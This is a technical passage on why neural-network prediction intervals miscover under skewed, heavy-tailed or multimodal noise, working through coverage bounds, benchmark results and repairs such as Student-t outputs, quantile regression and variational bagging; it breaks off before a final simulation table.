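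In the exponential row, the lower bound of the 95% interval is below zero, where no exponential outcome can fall, so every miss is above the upper bound. The total miss rate is close to the nominal 5%, but someone who uses the upper bound to plan for high values will see it exceeded 5.2% of the time instead of 2.5%. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) reports the reverse in simulations with negatively skewed outcomes. Overall coverage was satisfactory, but the standard intervals undercovered in the lower tail and overcovered in the upper one.

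Uncertainty in tree height estimates can be skewed. *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* (2026) predicts the bounds of each interval directly, so they need not be symmetric. In its 90% intervals, the upper bound was typically 2.54 m above the median prediction and the lower bound 0.8 m below it. A symmetric interval of the same width, centered on the median, would extend 1.67 m each way, about twice as far down as necessary and not far enough up.

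Sluijterman and colleagues tested how the shape of the noise affects deep ensembles by simulating outcomes with normal noise, Student-t noise with three degrees of freedom and very skewed gamma noise, all with the same variance. They retrained the networks on 100 datasets for each type of noise and scored the confidence intervals by the average squared gap between coverage at each input and the nominal level. For 80% intervals, the score was 0.11 with both normal and Student-t noise and 0.13 with gamma noise. These scores correspond to typical gaps of 33 to 36 percentage points, so coverage was already poor with normal noise. Sluijterman and colleagues attribute the worst cases to bias in the networks' predictions, and they found that non-normal noise mattered much less than a large bias.

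The prediction intervals lost their calibration under gamma noise. With the exact mean and variance, a nominal 80% interval would cover 94% of outcomes, and a 95% interval would cover 96%. The shape of the noise may not explain all of the effect on the confidence intervals, because the gamma noise in the paper's formula averages 0.32 standard deviations instead of zero. The networks would learn a shifted function, and their confidence intervals would be centred in the wrong place.

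### How low coverage can fall

Two inequalities limit the damage that shape alone can do. Chebyshev's inequality holds for every distribution with a finite variance:

$$P(|Y-\mu|\ge k\sigma)\le \frac{1}{k^2}$$

At most $1/k^2$ of outcomes can be $k\sigma$ or more from the mean, because each of those outcomes has a squared distance of at least $k^2\sigma^2$, while the average squared distance over all outcomes is $\sigma^2$.

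The Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality gives a tighter limit for distributions with a single peak:

$$P(|Y-\mu|\ge k\sigma)\le \frac{4}{9k^2}\qquad\text{for } k\ge\sqrt{8/3}\approx 1.63$$

| Nominal coverage | $k$ | Lowest coverage, any shape | Lowest coverage, single peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.645 | 63% | 84% |
| 95% | 1.960 | 74% | 88% |
| 99% | 2.576 | 85% | 93% |

Only unusual distributions come close to these limits. To reach the 74% limit, 74% of the outcomes must equal the mean exactly and the rest must lie just outside the two bounds. To reach the 88% limit, 65% must equal the mean and the rest must be spread evenly up to 2.94 standard deviations on either side. At the 50% level, neither inequality guarantees any coverage.

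Chebyshev's argument also works when the predictions are biased, if the root mean squared error replaces $\sigma$. On any set of test records, an interval of ± 1.96 times the root mean squared error contains at least 74% of the outcomes, whatever their shape. Coverage of 40% or 60% therefore means that the intervals' standard deviations are too small for the errors. For intervals of constant width with coverage $C$,

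$$\frac{\text{standard deviation used in the interval}}{\text{root mean squared error}}\le\frac{1}{1.96\sqrt{1-C}}$$

If a nominal 95% Gaussian interval covers only 40% of outcomes, its standard deviation is at most 66% of the root mean squared error, and about 27% if the errors are normal. With 60% coverage, the figures are 81% and 43%. The shape of the error distribution alone therefore can't explain the 40% coverage that Kompa and colleagues measured for spread-only ensembles on the power-plant data. Even when the formula includes the noise variance, a collapsed variance output or a shared bias can reduce coverage just as much.

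### Estimating the variance from few errors

The calculations above assume that the variance is known, but in practice it comes from a limited number of errors. Its accuracy depends on the kurtosis $\kappa$, the average fourth power of the errors after dividing them by their standard deviation. The normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and heavier tails raise it. For $n$ independent errors, the relative standard error of the estimated variance is about

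$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa-1}{n}}$$

| Error distribution | 100 errors | 1,000 errors | 10,000 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (kurtosis 3) | 14% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| Laplace (kurtosis 6) | 22% | 7.1% | 2.2% |
| Exponential (kurtosis 9) | 28% | 8.9% | 2.8% |
| Kurtosis 301, as for the Facebook data below | 173% | 55% | 17% |

A Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom has infinite kurtosis, so the formula gives no useful value and the estimate converges slowly.

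Suppose that 97% of errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the other 3% are +10 or −10. If an engineer estimates the variance from 20 errors, there is a 54% chance that none of them is extreme. The estimated standard deviation is then about 1, and the nominal 95% interval, ± 1.96, covers 92% of new outcomes. With one extreme error, the estimate rises to about 2.4, and the interval, ± 4.8, covers 97%. That one error raises coverage by about five points but more than doubles the width. Anyone comparing the widths of two methods on data like these should therefore repeat the comparison with other calibration errors.

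### One outlier under the Gaussian loss

Networks that learn their own variance are more exposed to outliers. If the predicted variance is 1, a record with an error of 1 adds 0.5 to the Gaussian loss and a record with an error of 50 adds 1,250, as much as 2,500 ordinary records. The network can reduce this loss by moving its predicted mean towards the outlier or by raising the variance there. Raising the variance to 2,500 cuts the outlier's loss to 4.4.

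Kendall and Gal counted this down-weighting as a benefit. *Fully Heteroscedastic Count Regression with Deep Double Poisson Networks* (2024) defines it formally and calls it learnable attenuation.

The intervals get worse in exchange. A smooth network can't raise the variance at one record and leave similar records alone. Suppose that 100 records have nearly the same inputs, 99 have errors with a variance of 1, and one has an error of 50. The average squared error is

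$$\frac{99\times 1+50^2}{100}\approx 26$$

so the network learns a standard deviation of 5.1 for all 100. The 95% interval is then ± 10.0, about five times as wide as the 99 ordinary records need, and it covers 99% of the outcomes.

If a network is flexible enough to pass through every training outcome, including the outlier, its predicted variance collapses. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) adds that the collapse accelerates, because the gradient that pushes the variance down is proportional to $1/\sigma^2$. The same outlier can therefore make intervals much too wide in a small network and much too narrow in a large one.

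In a small experiment, *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs* (2025) added extreme values to training data whose normal noise grew with the input. One network had a single hidden layer of 16 units and predicted a normal distribution, and its 90% intervals covered 95% of outcomes. A network that predicted the quantiles directly reached 90% coverage with narrower intervals. The first network's mild overcoverage is expected because it was too small to fit the outliers exactly.

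### Noise that changes with the input

Errors can look heavy-tailed even when the noise at each input is normal. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for 90% of records and 5 for the other 10%, the average variance is $0.9\times1+0.1\times25=3.4$ and the pooled errors have a kurtosis of 16.5. A constant 95% interval based on this variance is ±3.6. It covers nearly all the low-noise records but only 53% of the high-noise ones, and overall coverage is 95.3%.

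Even if a histogram of the pooled errors has heavy tails, replacing the normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one would not help, because the interval would still have the same width for quiet and noisy records. A better check is to divide each error by the standard deviation predicted for that record. If the results look normal, the assumption of a normal distribution was not the problem. If the network predicts a constant standard deviation, the division does not change the shape of the histogram, so the engineer has to compare the size of the errors across groups of inputs instead.

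Chebyshev's limit doesn't guarantee coverage for the noisy records either, because it applies only to the group of records over which the variance is right, which here is the whole population. Within a smaller group, coverage can fall to zero.

### Two peaks, limits and zeros

The distribution of an outcome can have two peaks when an unrecorded input switches between two states. Suppose a machine produces about 10 units in one state and about 20 in the other, with normal noise of standard deviation 1, and the states are equally likely. The mean is 15 and the standard deviation is 5.1, so the Gaussian 95% interval runs from 5 to 25. It covers almost every outcome, although outcomes rarely fall near its centre. Two separate ranges of ± 1.96 around 10 and 20 would cover 95% with a total width of 7.8 instead of 20. The Gaussian 50% interval runs from 11.6 to 18.4 and covers only 6% of outcomes.

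Unequal states can cause undercoverage at 95% too. If the machine is in the higher state 15% of the time, the mean is 11.5 and the interval runs from 4.2 to 18.8. Coverage is 87%, and nearly all the misses come from the higher state. An ensemble may not reveal this. Each member learns the average of the two states, so they can all predict the same value, even though the machine almost never produces it.

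Outcomes such as rainfall or insurance claims are often exactly zero. Suppose 80% of outcomes are zero and the rest follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10. The overall mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 6, so the 95% Gaussian interval runs from −9.8 to 13.8. It covers 94.9% of all outcomes but misses a quarter of those that are not zero. About 40% of its width lies below zero, where no outcome can fall, so cutting it off at zero makes it narrower without changing the coverage. The same applies to any known limit, such as the full capacity of a power plant.

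### Ten datasets, two of them extremely skewed

In 2021, Dewolf and colleagues saw the effect of outliers on real data when they compared interval methods on ten public datasets. They standardised every input and outcome, made 50 random splits with 20% of the records for testing, and set the nominal coverage to 90%. Their networks had one hidden layer of 64 units and trained for at most 100 passes through the data.

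The comparison included dropout with 50 passes and no noise term, the same method with a variance output, and a deep ensemble of five networks with variance outputs. Each cell below shows coverage, then the average interval width in standard deviations of the outcome. Skewness, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution, and kurtosis describe the outcomes, not the prediction errors.

| Dataset (records) | Skewness, kurtosis | Dropout, spread only | Dropout with noise variance | Deep ensemble |
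|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength (1,030) | 0.4, 2.7 | 58% (0.53) | 94% (1.21) | 93% (1.19) |
| Naval propulsion (11,934) | 0.0, 1.8 | 96% (0.35) | 100% (0.59) | 99.5% (1.92) |
| Power plant (9,568) | 0.3, 2.0 | 35% (0.20) | 94% (0.83) | 94% (0.82) |
| Robot arm, puma32H (8,192) | 0.0, 3.0 | 67% (0.53) | 95% (1.05) | 95% (1.03) |
| Property prices (372) | 1.3, 5.2 | 87% (0.49) | 97% (0.70) | 96% (0.78) |
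| Crime rates (1,994) | 1.5, 4.8 | 55% (0.66) | 93% (1.68) | 94% (1.85) |
| Facebook comments (40,949) | 14.3, 301 | 80% (0.31) | 97% (not given) | 96% (not given) |
| Blog comments (52,397) | 12.7, 235 | 61% (0.28) | 97% (not given) | 96% (not given) |
| City traffic (135) | 1.1, 3.7 | 47% (1.00) | 87% (2.08) | 88% (2.23) |
| School test scores (2,161) | 0.3, 2.6 | 31% (0.75) | 88% (2.87) | 90% (2.96) |

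The spread-only intervals averaged 62% coverage. A non-Gaussian shape alone cannot lower the coverage of a 90% interval below 63%, but these intervals covered less than that on six datasets, so the missing noise variance is the more likely explanation. With the noise variance included, both methods averaged 94%.

On the Facebook and blog data, the two methods that output a variance had coverage of 96% to 97%, which alone would suggest mild overcoverage. But their average interval widths differed by about two orders of magnitude from those of the other methods and datasets, and Dewolf and colleagues left them out as nonsensical. They attribute this to the Gaussian loss, which cannot discard outliers.

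A normal distribution fits the Facebook outcomes badly. Their middle 90% spans only 0.86 standard deviations, compared with 3.29 for a normal distribution. An approximate Gaussian process, which also assumes normal noise, gave intervals that covered 98% and were 2.57 standard deviations wide, three times the width of that middle range, which ignores the inputs. The normal shape therefore explains intervals that are a few times too wide. The rest of the hundredfold excess probably comes from how the networks learned their variances. If a network predicts the logarithm of the variance, an output that is 9.2 too high at an unusual input makes the interval 100 times too wide, and a few such records can dominate the average width.

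Dewolf and colleagues tried three changes on the skewed data:

- Leaving the noise variance out of the formula brought the widths back to normal, but the intervals then lost coverage, much like those of ordinary dropout.
- Discarding records above a threshold reduced the skewness, and the widths fell sharply. This suggests that the extreme outcomes caused the problem, but it isn't a solution for someone who has to predict those outcomes.
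- Predicting the logarithm of the outcome made the predictions much more accurate but did not improve the intervals.

They also defend the wide intervals, arguing that a network has almost no information about the outcomes near an outlier, so a very wide interval there may reflect the uncertainty better than a narrow one. This is reasonable for an unusual post that might attract thousands of comments, but it is a poor defence of the average width, because other methods covered 90% of the same outcomes with intervals less than half a standard deviation wide.

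Intervals can also be too wide for other reasons, as in the naval data. The outcome there is not skewed, but the ensemble's intervals were more than three times as wide as those of dropout with noise variance. The ensemble also predicted worse, explaining 81% of the variance in the outcomes, compared with 99% for dropout. Its poor fit is a more likely cause of the extra width than the shape of the noise.

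### Conformal adjustment of the same intervals

Dewolf and colleagues then applied conformal prediction to every method, training each model on half of the training records and using the other half as a calibration set. Coverage for all three methods in the table moved to between 89% and 91% on every dataset.

The widths did not all recover. For the two methods with variance outputs, the average widths on the Facebook and blog data were still out of range after the adjustment. The version of conformal prediction used here moves both bounds of every interval by the same amount. Taking a little off each end is enough to lower coverage from 96% to 90%, but it barely changes an interval that is hundreds of standard deviations wide. The adjustment worked much better on models that never learned a variance from the outliers:

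| Conformal intervals around | Width, Facebook comments | Width, blog comments |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary network | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| A random forest | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Spread-only dropout | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| A network that predicts quantiles | 0.29 | 0.27 |

All eight of these covered 90% of records, but the 10% they missed could include nearly every post with a very large number of comments. Dewolf and colleagues did not measure conditional coverage, so their results can't rule this out.

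Giving up half of the training data also hurt the ensemble on the robot-arm data, where the share of variance it explained fell from 93% to 70% and its intervals widened from 1.03 to 1.62. On the crime data, where the ensemble had overcovered, the adjustment narrowed the intervals from 1.85 to 1.65.

In another experiment, they used three-quarters of the records for training and one-quarter for calibration. Coverage did not change significantly, and the intervals were 7% narrower on average. They also trained and calibrated on the same full training set, which breaks the method's assumptions. Coverage then fell sharply for some models, because errors on training data are smaller than errors on new data. In *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification*, Dewolf adds that the intervals also became much wider when the same data were used for both steps,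 which is hard to reconcile with his explanation that overfitting makes them too optimistic.

### A Bayesian network with the wrong likelihood

Assuming normal noise in a Bayesian neural network affects the posterior as well as the final interval. If the true noise is not normal, no setting of the weights gives the true distribution of outcomes. As data accumulate, the posterior still concentrates on the model with the highest average log-likelihood on real data.

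The average loss under a normal likelihood is smallest when the model predicts the true mean and variance. When the outputs are not Gaussian, that model's intervals have the coverage shown in the table of shapes above, and more data do not remove this miscoverage.

The spread of the posterior can also be wrong. Fan and colleagues describe it with two matrices, both evaluated at the best wrong model $\theta_0$:

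$$V=-\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla^2\log p(y\mid\theta_0)\big]\qquad\quad D=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log p(y\mid\theta_0)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid\theta_0)^\top\big]$$

$V$ is the average curvature of the log-likelihood, and $D$ measures how much its gradient varies from record to record. With $n$ records, the posterior has a covariance of about $V^{-1}/n$. But if someone collected new data many times and refitted the model, the estimates would vary with covariance

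$$\frac{1}{n}\,V^{-1}DV^{-1}$$

Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance. If the likelihood is correct, $D$ equals $V$ and the two covariances agree. If the likelihood is wrong, a 95% credible interval generally does not contain $\theta_0$ 95% of the time, even with unlimited data.

The simplest case is estimating an average outcome. If the model fixes the noise variance at 4 when the true value is 16, then $V=1/4$ and $D=16/4^2=1$. The posterior variance is $4/n$, but the estimate's actual variance is $4\times1\times4/n=16/n$. The posterior's standard deviation is therefore half of what it should be, and its 95% interval contains the true average 67% of the time. If the model has the right noise variance, $V$ and $D$ are equal whatever the shape of the noise, so in a large sample the shape does not affect the coverage of the interval for the average.

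The shape of the noise distribution does matter when the model estimates the noise variance. With the mean known, the posterior gives this estimate a variance of $2\sigma^4/n$, but the sandwich formula gives $(\kappa-1)\sigma^4/n$, where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis of the noise. In large samples, the 95% credible interval for the noise variance contains the true value 78% of the time for Laplace noise, 67% for exponential noise and 13% for noise with a kurtosis of 301. A Bayesian network can therefore give a narrow credible interval for the noise variance even when the estimate depends on a few extreme records.

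The error can be in either direction when the noise variance changes with the input. One example is a line through the origin, $y=\theta x+\varepsilon$, where $x$ is 1 or 3 with equal probability. The model assumes a constant noise variance of 5, which is the true average in both cases below.

| True noise variance | Posterior variance of the slope × $n$ | Sandwich variance × $n$ | Coverage of the 95% credible interval for the slope |
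|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at $x=1$, 9 at $x=3$ | 1 | 1.64 | 87% |
| 9 at $x=1$, 1 at $x=3$ | 1 | 0.36 | 99.9% |

*Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) likewise concludes, more generally, that credible sets can be overconfident or conservative, depending on the true distribution. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) warns that Bayesian uncertainty estimates may be too optimistic to be useful in practice.

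As with the mean-field error, the error in the posterior variance has little effect on a prediction interval, because most of the interval's width comes from the noise in the next outcome. In the first row of the table, with 100 training records, the nominal 95% prediction interval at $x=3$ covers 85.6% of outcomes. Replacing the posterior variance with the sandwich variance raises coverage only to 85.9%. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from using a noise variance of 5 when the true value is 9.

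Intervals for a model's parameters don't include the outcome noise that can hide errors in prediction intervals. *Semiparametric Bayesian structure learning of nonparanormal directed acyclic graphs with local–global shrinkage* (2026) measured the coverage of nominal 95% credible intervals for a causal effect among 20 variables, in 200 simulations of 300 records each. When the data were heavy-tailed or log-normal, coverage fell as low as 49% for Bayesian models that assume normal data. It stayed close to 95% for a method that uses only the ranks of the data.

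The sandwich formula is only a rough guide for neural networks. The theorems behind it require $V$ to be invertible and the data to favour a single best setting of the weights, and networks with many weights and interchangeable hidden units usually meet neither condition. The mean-field approximation also changes the covariance, so a Bayesian network's spread can be wrong because of both its likelihood and its approximation, and the two errors can add up or partly cancel.

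## Repairs that change the model or its training

An interval that includes a noise variance can still miscover because the outcomes are not normal, because training gave the variance output the wrong values, or because the networks agree too closely. Each fault needs its own repair, and one model can have several. In *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), an ensemble predicted forest biomass and used only the spread among its networks to estimate uncertainty. It had 41.8% of outcomes within one standard deviation, compared with 68.3% for a normal distribution. Networks that also learned a variance raised this to 71.4%, which suggests slightly wide intervals. But the errors divided by their predicted standard deviations had a standard deviation of 1.76 instead of 1. A minority of the errors must therefore have been far larger than predicted,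 either because the errors had heavy tails or because some predicted variances were much too small.

### Student-t and Laplace outputs

A network with Student-t outputs predicts a location $\mu$, a scale $s$ and the degrees of freedom $\nu$, which set how heavy the tails are. Its loss on one record, leaving out terms that depend only on $\nu$, is

$$\log s+\frac{\nu+1}{2}\log\!\left(1+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\nu s^2}\right)$$

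The 95% interval is $\mu$ plus or minus $s$ times the Student-t multiplier, which is 3.18 for three degrees of freedom.

The logarithm in the Student-t loss limits the influence of outliers. Under the Gaussian loss, the earlier outlier, with an error of 50, counted as much as 2,500 errors of size 1. Under the Student-t loss with $s=1$ and $\nu=3$, it counts as much as 23. The outlier therefore does less to widen the intervals of similar records.

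*Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs* tests this design at a nominal level of 90%. On the data with added outliers, the Student-t network matched the Gaussian network's coverage with intervals 18% narrower. The largest test used 10,000 student records with scores from 10 to 100. Each cell shows coverage, then average width:

| Hidden layers × units | Gaussian outputs | Student-t outputs | Quantile outputs |
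|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 91.9% (199.0) | 89.8% (6.8) | 89.8% (8.3) |
| 2 × 32 | 96.1% (94.8) | 89.6% (6.7) | 89.2% (6.7) |
| 3 × 8 | 97.7% (119.8) | 95.7% (11.0) | 90.0% (6.8) |
| 3 × 32 | 89.6% (9.0) | 92.7% (7.0) | 90.0% (7.5) |

The normal shape can't fully explain the wide Gaussian intervals, though the paper attributes them to it. Numbers between 10 and 100 have a standard deviation of at most 45, so a normal 90% interval with the right variance is at most 148 wide. The average width was 199, so the network must have learned the wrong variances. The Student-t loss may have helped mainly by making training more stable. With it, the largest network took only 2.7 seconds to train, against 2.0 for the Gaussian version.

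Hsia, Heyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Likelihood distributions*, also used a Student-t likelihood, in mean-field Bayesian networks with the degrees of freedom fixed at 5. On the power-plant data, it gave a better CRPS than the normal or skew-normal likelihood for all nine network shapes. It was usually better on simulated data too, even when the noise was normal or skewed, although the normal likelihood did better on small samples with normal noise. The calibration plots hardly changed, so the gain came from more accurate predictions and narrower distributions. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether a Student-t likelihood repairs undercoverage.

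The design used by Hsia and colleagues also limits how far their result generalizes. Their networks had no noise output, so they set the scale of the likelihood from the spread of predictions across weight draws, and that spread had to represent the noise. With $\nu=2$ degrees of freedom the CRPS was 4.54, against 0.14 with $\nu=5$. Their formula multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt{(\nu-2)/\nu}$, which is zero at $\nu=2$, so this gap doesn't show that very heavy tails are harmful.

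A Laplace output needs only a location $\mu$ and a scale $b$. Its loss is $|y-\mu|/b+\log b$, and its 95% interval is $\mu\pm3.00\,b$.

### Mixtures and normalizing flows

None of these distributions can represent two peaks. A mixture density network can, because it predicts the weights, means and variances of several normal distributions:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(x)\,\mathcal{N}\big(y;\mu_k(x),\sigma_k^2(x)\big)$$

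For the earlier machine that produces either about 10 or about 20 units, a mixture with two components could give two short ranges instead of one wide interval. The components need not be normal distributions. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of forecasting methods, describes mixtures of beta distributions for power generation, which has lower and upper limits, and mixtures of circular distributions for pedestrians' walking directions.

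According to the survey, training can become unstable when mixture components collapse. If a component centres on a single training outcome and its variance shrinks towards zero, the density at that outcome grows without limit, and so does the training likelihood. Setting a minimum variance prevents this, and validation data can help choose the number of components.

A normalizing flow starts from a standard normal variable $z$ and passes it through an increasing function $T$ whose shape depends on the input. The loss is $z^2/2+\log T'(z)$, where $z$ is the value that $T$ maps to the observed outcome. Because an increasing function keeps values in order, the 95% interval runs from $T(-1.96)$ to $T(1.96)$, and it can be asymmetric. A flexible flow can also collapse by making $T$ nearly flat at the training outcomes.

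### Quantile outputs

A network can also predict the two bounds directly, without assuming any shape. For the quantile at level $\tau$, it minimises the pinball loss:

$$\rho_\tau(y,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

A 95% interval uses $\tau=0.025$ for the lower bound and $\tau=0.975$ for the upper one. To see why the loss targets quantiles, let $p$ be the share of outcomes below $q$. Raising $q$ by a small amount $\delta$ adds $(1-\tau)\delta$ for each outcome below it and saves $\tau\delta$ for each outcome above it, so the average loss changes by

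$$\delta\big[(1-\tau)p-\tau(1-p)\big]=\delta\,(p-\tau)$$

If only 90% of outcomes lie below the upper bound, raising the bound reduces the loss until the share reaches 97.5%. The sum of the two pinball losses, multiplied by 40, equals the interval score at the 95% level, so this network trains on the score later used to evaluate it.

Each bound in quantile regression depends on few records, because only 25 of 1,000 outcomes should lie above the 97.5% quantile. A network can also reach zero pinball loss by placing both bounds exactly on every training outcome, which leaves intervals of zero width that do not cover new outcomes. On the building-energy data, *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs* reports median coverage of 89.9% with 8 hidden units, 88.0% with 16 and 84.7% with 32, at a nominal 90%. Widening the intervals by 20% would have corrected much of this undercoverage,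 but the loss provides no incentive to do so.

Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) note in *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* that quantile regression has no finite-sample coverage guarantee. It also leaves out model variance, so its intervals won't necessarily widen at unfamiliar inputs. Conformalized quantile regression uses a calibration set to address the missing guarantee.

### Reweighting the Gaussian loss

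The predicted variance may be wrong even when a normal distribution is adequate. In the Gaussian loss, the gradient with respect to the predicted mean is the error divided by the predicted variance. When the network fits a region badly early in training, it predicts a high variance there. This reduces the influence of that region's training examples, so the fit may stay bad and the variance high.

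The beta-weighted likelihood, which Seitzer and colleagues proposed in 2022, multiplies each record's loss by a power of its own predicted variance:

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta=\big[\sigma^{2\beta}\big]_{\text{fixed}}\left(\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac12\log\sigma^2\right)$$

The software treats the factor in square brackets as a constant when it computes gradients. For a record with a predicted variance of 16, the gradient for the mean is the error times 1/16 at $\beta=0$ (the ordinary loss), 1/4 at $\beta=0.5$, and 1 at $\beta=1$ (as with squared error). The change takes one line of code and adds one setting to tune, $\beta$.

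Whatever the value of $\beta$, the weighted loss trains the variance output to match the average squared error on the training records, which is too small if the network overfits. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tested the weighting on networks that infer the parameters of a simulation from its output. With $\beta=1$, the test log-likelihood rose by about 0.9, less than a tenth of the gain from the paper's own repair, and the networks stayed overconfident. They also stayed overconfident with a second loss, which trains the mean on squared error and treats it as a constant in the variance term. With that loss, the variance term could still change the layers that the mean and variance outputs share.

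### Fitting the variance after the mean

Yi and Bessa (2025), in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, separate the tasks completely:

1. Train a network on squared error to predict the mean.
2. Freeze it and train a second network on its squared errors. If the noise is normal, these follow a Gamma distribution whose mean is the noise variance.
3. Train a Bayesian network for the mean, holding the noise variance fixed. Its posterior gives the model variance.
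4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the round under which the data are most probable.

In work from 2024, training the mean and variance together gave worse estimates of both, even with reweighted losses. Training them separately stops a poor variance estimate from spoiling the mean, but the variance is still fitted to errors on the training records. If the mean network overfits, those errors are too small.

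The repair is to learn the variance from records the mean network has not seen. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* trains an ordinary network for the mean, freezes it, and fits a small variance model on held-out records with the Gaussian loss. The variance model is a weighted sum of the network's hidden-layer outputs, passed through a function that keeps it positive, so it adds almost no computation to a prediction.

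The choice of layers matters because a network trained only to predict the mean may discard information about the noise. For example, an input that affects only the scatter of outcomes does not help predict the mean, so it may be lost by the last layer. Earlier layers are more likely to have kept it.

This method had the best test likelihood for most of the molecular properties in the QM9 dataset. For a molecule's internal energy at absolute zero, the negative log-likelihood was −3.46, compared with −2.86 for the beta-weighted loss and −2.85 for a constant variance. The beta-weighted loss had the best likelihood for polarizability, where it also predicted the mean much better. The paper found that many of the existing losses work well if training continues until the mean converges and the variance is then recalibrated on held-out data. Without held-out data, the predicted variances shrank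 to nearly zero. Whether the variance is fitted to training errors or held-out errors therefore seems to matter more than the choice of loss.

Holding out records to fit the variance leaves fewer for training, which is a problem when data are scarce. Cross-fitting avoids this by dividing the training data into parts, predicting each part with a network trained on the others, and fitting the variance to all of the prediction errors. It requires training one extra network per part.

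### Variational bagging

A well-trained noise variance does not help where the model variance is too small, as it can be in a mean-field Bayesian network. In November 2025, Fan and colleagues proposed to restore the missing part by resampling the data:

1. Draw $M$ records at random, with replacement, from the $n$ training records.
2. Fit a mean-field network to them.
3. Repeat $B$ times.
4. Average the $B$ approximate posteriors. To predict, pick one of the networks at random and draw weights from its posterior.

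Each mean-field posterior treats the weights as independent, but its centre moves from one resample to the next. For a straight line, a resample that gives a steeper slope also gives a lower intercept, so the centres are correlated in the way that the exact posterior is. The average includes this movement. With $V$ and $D$ as in the sandwich covariance, and $\tilde V$ for $V$ with everything off its diagonal set to zero, the covariance in large samples is

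$$\frac{1}{M}\Big(\underbrace{\tilde V^{-1}}_{\text{within each posterior}}+\underbrace{V^{-1}DV^{-1}}_{\text{movement of the centres}}\Big)$$

The movement term is the covariance the method aims for, and it is right even if the likelihood is wrong. For the earlier straight line, whose slope and intercept had a correlation of −0.9, the model variances are:

| Input | Exact | Mean-field | Bagged, $M=n$ | Bagged, $M=2n$ |
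|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=1$, near the data | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| $x=-1$, far from the data | 3.80 | 0.38 | 4.18 | 2.09 |

Bagging makes the band widen away from the data, unlike the mean-field band. With $M=n$, the bagged band is too wide near the data. With $M=2n$, a nominal 95% band for the function at $x=-1$ contains only 85% of the exact posterior. Fan and colleagues' formula for the best $M$ gives $1.1n$ at $x=-1$ and $2.9n$ at $x=1$, so no single value suits every input.

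They also suggest a correction for $M=n$ when the model is right: halve the variances and leave the covariances alone. This assumes that the two terms in the formula have the same diagonal, which holds only if the weights are uncorrelated. In the example, halving reduces the bagged variance of each weight from 1.19 to 0.60, but two weights with variances of 0.60 can't have a covariance of −0.9. Subtracting the average mean-field variance, 0.19, from 1.19 gives the correct variance of 1.

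Their neural-network simulations used ten resamples with $M=2n$. The networks assumed normal noise, but the errors followed a Student-t or Laplace distribution. The coverage of nominal 95% prediction intervals was:

| Regression | Errors | Variational inference | With bagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Student-t | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Straight line | Laplace | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Curve, $\sin(x)/(1+x^2)$ | Student-t | 93.2% | 95.3% |
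| Curve, $\sin(x)/(1+x^2)$ | Laplace | 92.9% | 95.7% |
| Seven inputs | Student-t | 93.0% | 94.8% |
| Seven inputs | Laplace | 93.5% | 95.0% |

Bagging improved coverage in all six cases, but the original shortfall was only 1.2 to 2.1 percentage points, so these simulations don't test bagging on a badly undercovering network. The noise in the outcomes hides most errors in the model variance, and a normal interval with exactly the right mean and variance covers only 93.7% of Laplace outcomes. The Laplace shortfall may therefore come mostly from the shape of the noise, in which case bagging would have compensated by widening the intervals. In the curve example, they would have widened by about 19% if their width was constant and their centre correct. Fan and colleagues do not report widths.

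They also measured coverage on the original data, which the networks had trained on, so coverage of new records could be lower. Together, ten networks trained on $2n$ records each process twenty times as many records per pass as one ordinary fit. Part of the gain may come from having ten networks, since Sheinkman and Wade improved coverage by combining ten mean-field networks from different starts. Comparing the method with such an ensemble would separate this effect from the rest of the gain.

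### The calibration interval

Resampling is one way to allow for uncertainty about the fitted function. In September 2025, Wu and Politis proposed another in *Calibration Prediction Interval for Non-parametric Regression and Neural Networks*. Their method also does not assume a normal distribution. It fixes a value and learns the probability, the reverse of quantile regression.

1. Place a grid of 200 equally spaced values $q_1,\dots,q_{200}$ between the smallest and largest training outcomes.
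2. For each grid value, train a network on squared error to predict 1 if the outcome is at most $q_j$ and 0 if not. Its output estimates $P(Y\le q_j\mid x)$.
3. Adjust the estimates so that they never fall as $q_j$ rises.
4. Take as the lower bound the highest grid value with an estimated probability of at most 2.5%, and as the upper bound the lowest one with at least 97.5%.
5. For small samples, move each bound one grid step further out.

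The method needs 200 networks, although they can all train at the same time. Steps 4 and 5 round outwards to allow for estimation error, but the size of this allowance depends on the grid spacing, because the method doesn't measure how much the networks would change with different training data. The bounds also can't go beyond the range of the training outcomes.

Wu and Politis prove that, under strong conditions, the version with step 5 covers at least 95% at every input, even in a finite sample. The outcomes must be bounded and vary smoothly with the input, every network must be as good as the best network of its size, and neighbouring grid values must differ in probability by more than the networks' errors. They call this guarantee hardly achievable in practice. The probabilities rise by at most 1 over the whole grid, so with 200 values some neighbours differ by about half a percentage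 point or less, and the networks' errors would have to be smaller than that.

Their simulations compared the method, without step 5, with a normal interval from two networks, one for the mean and one for the average of $Y^2$. These are the results for 2,000 training records and two hidden layers of 10 units, averaged over 500 repetitions:

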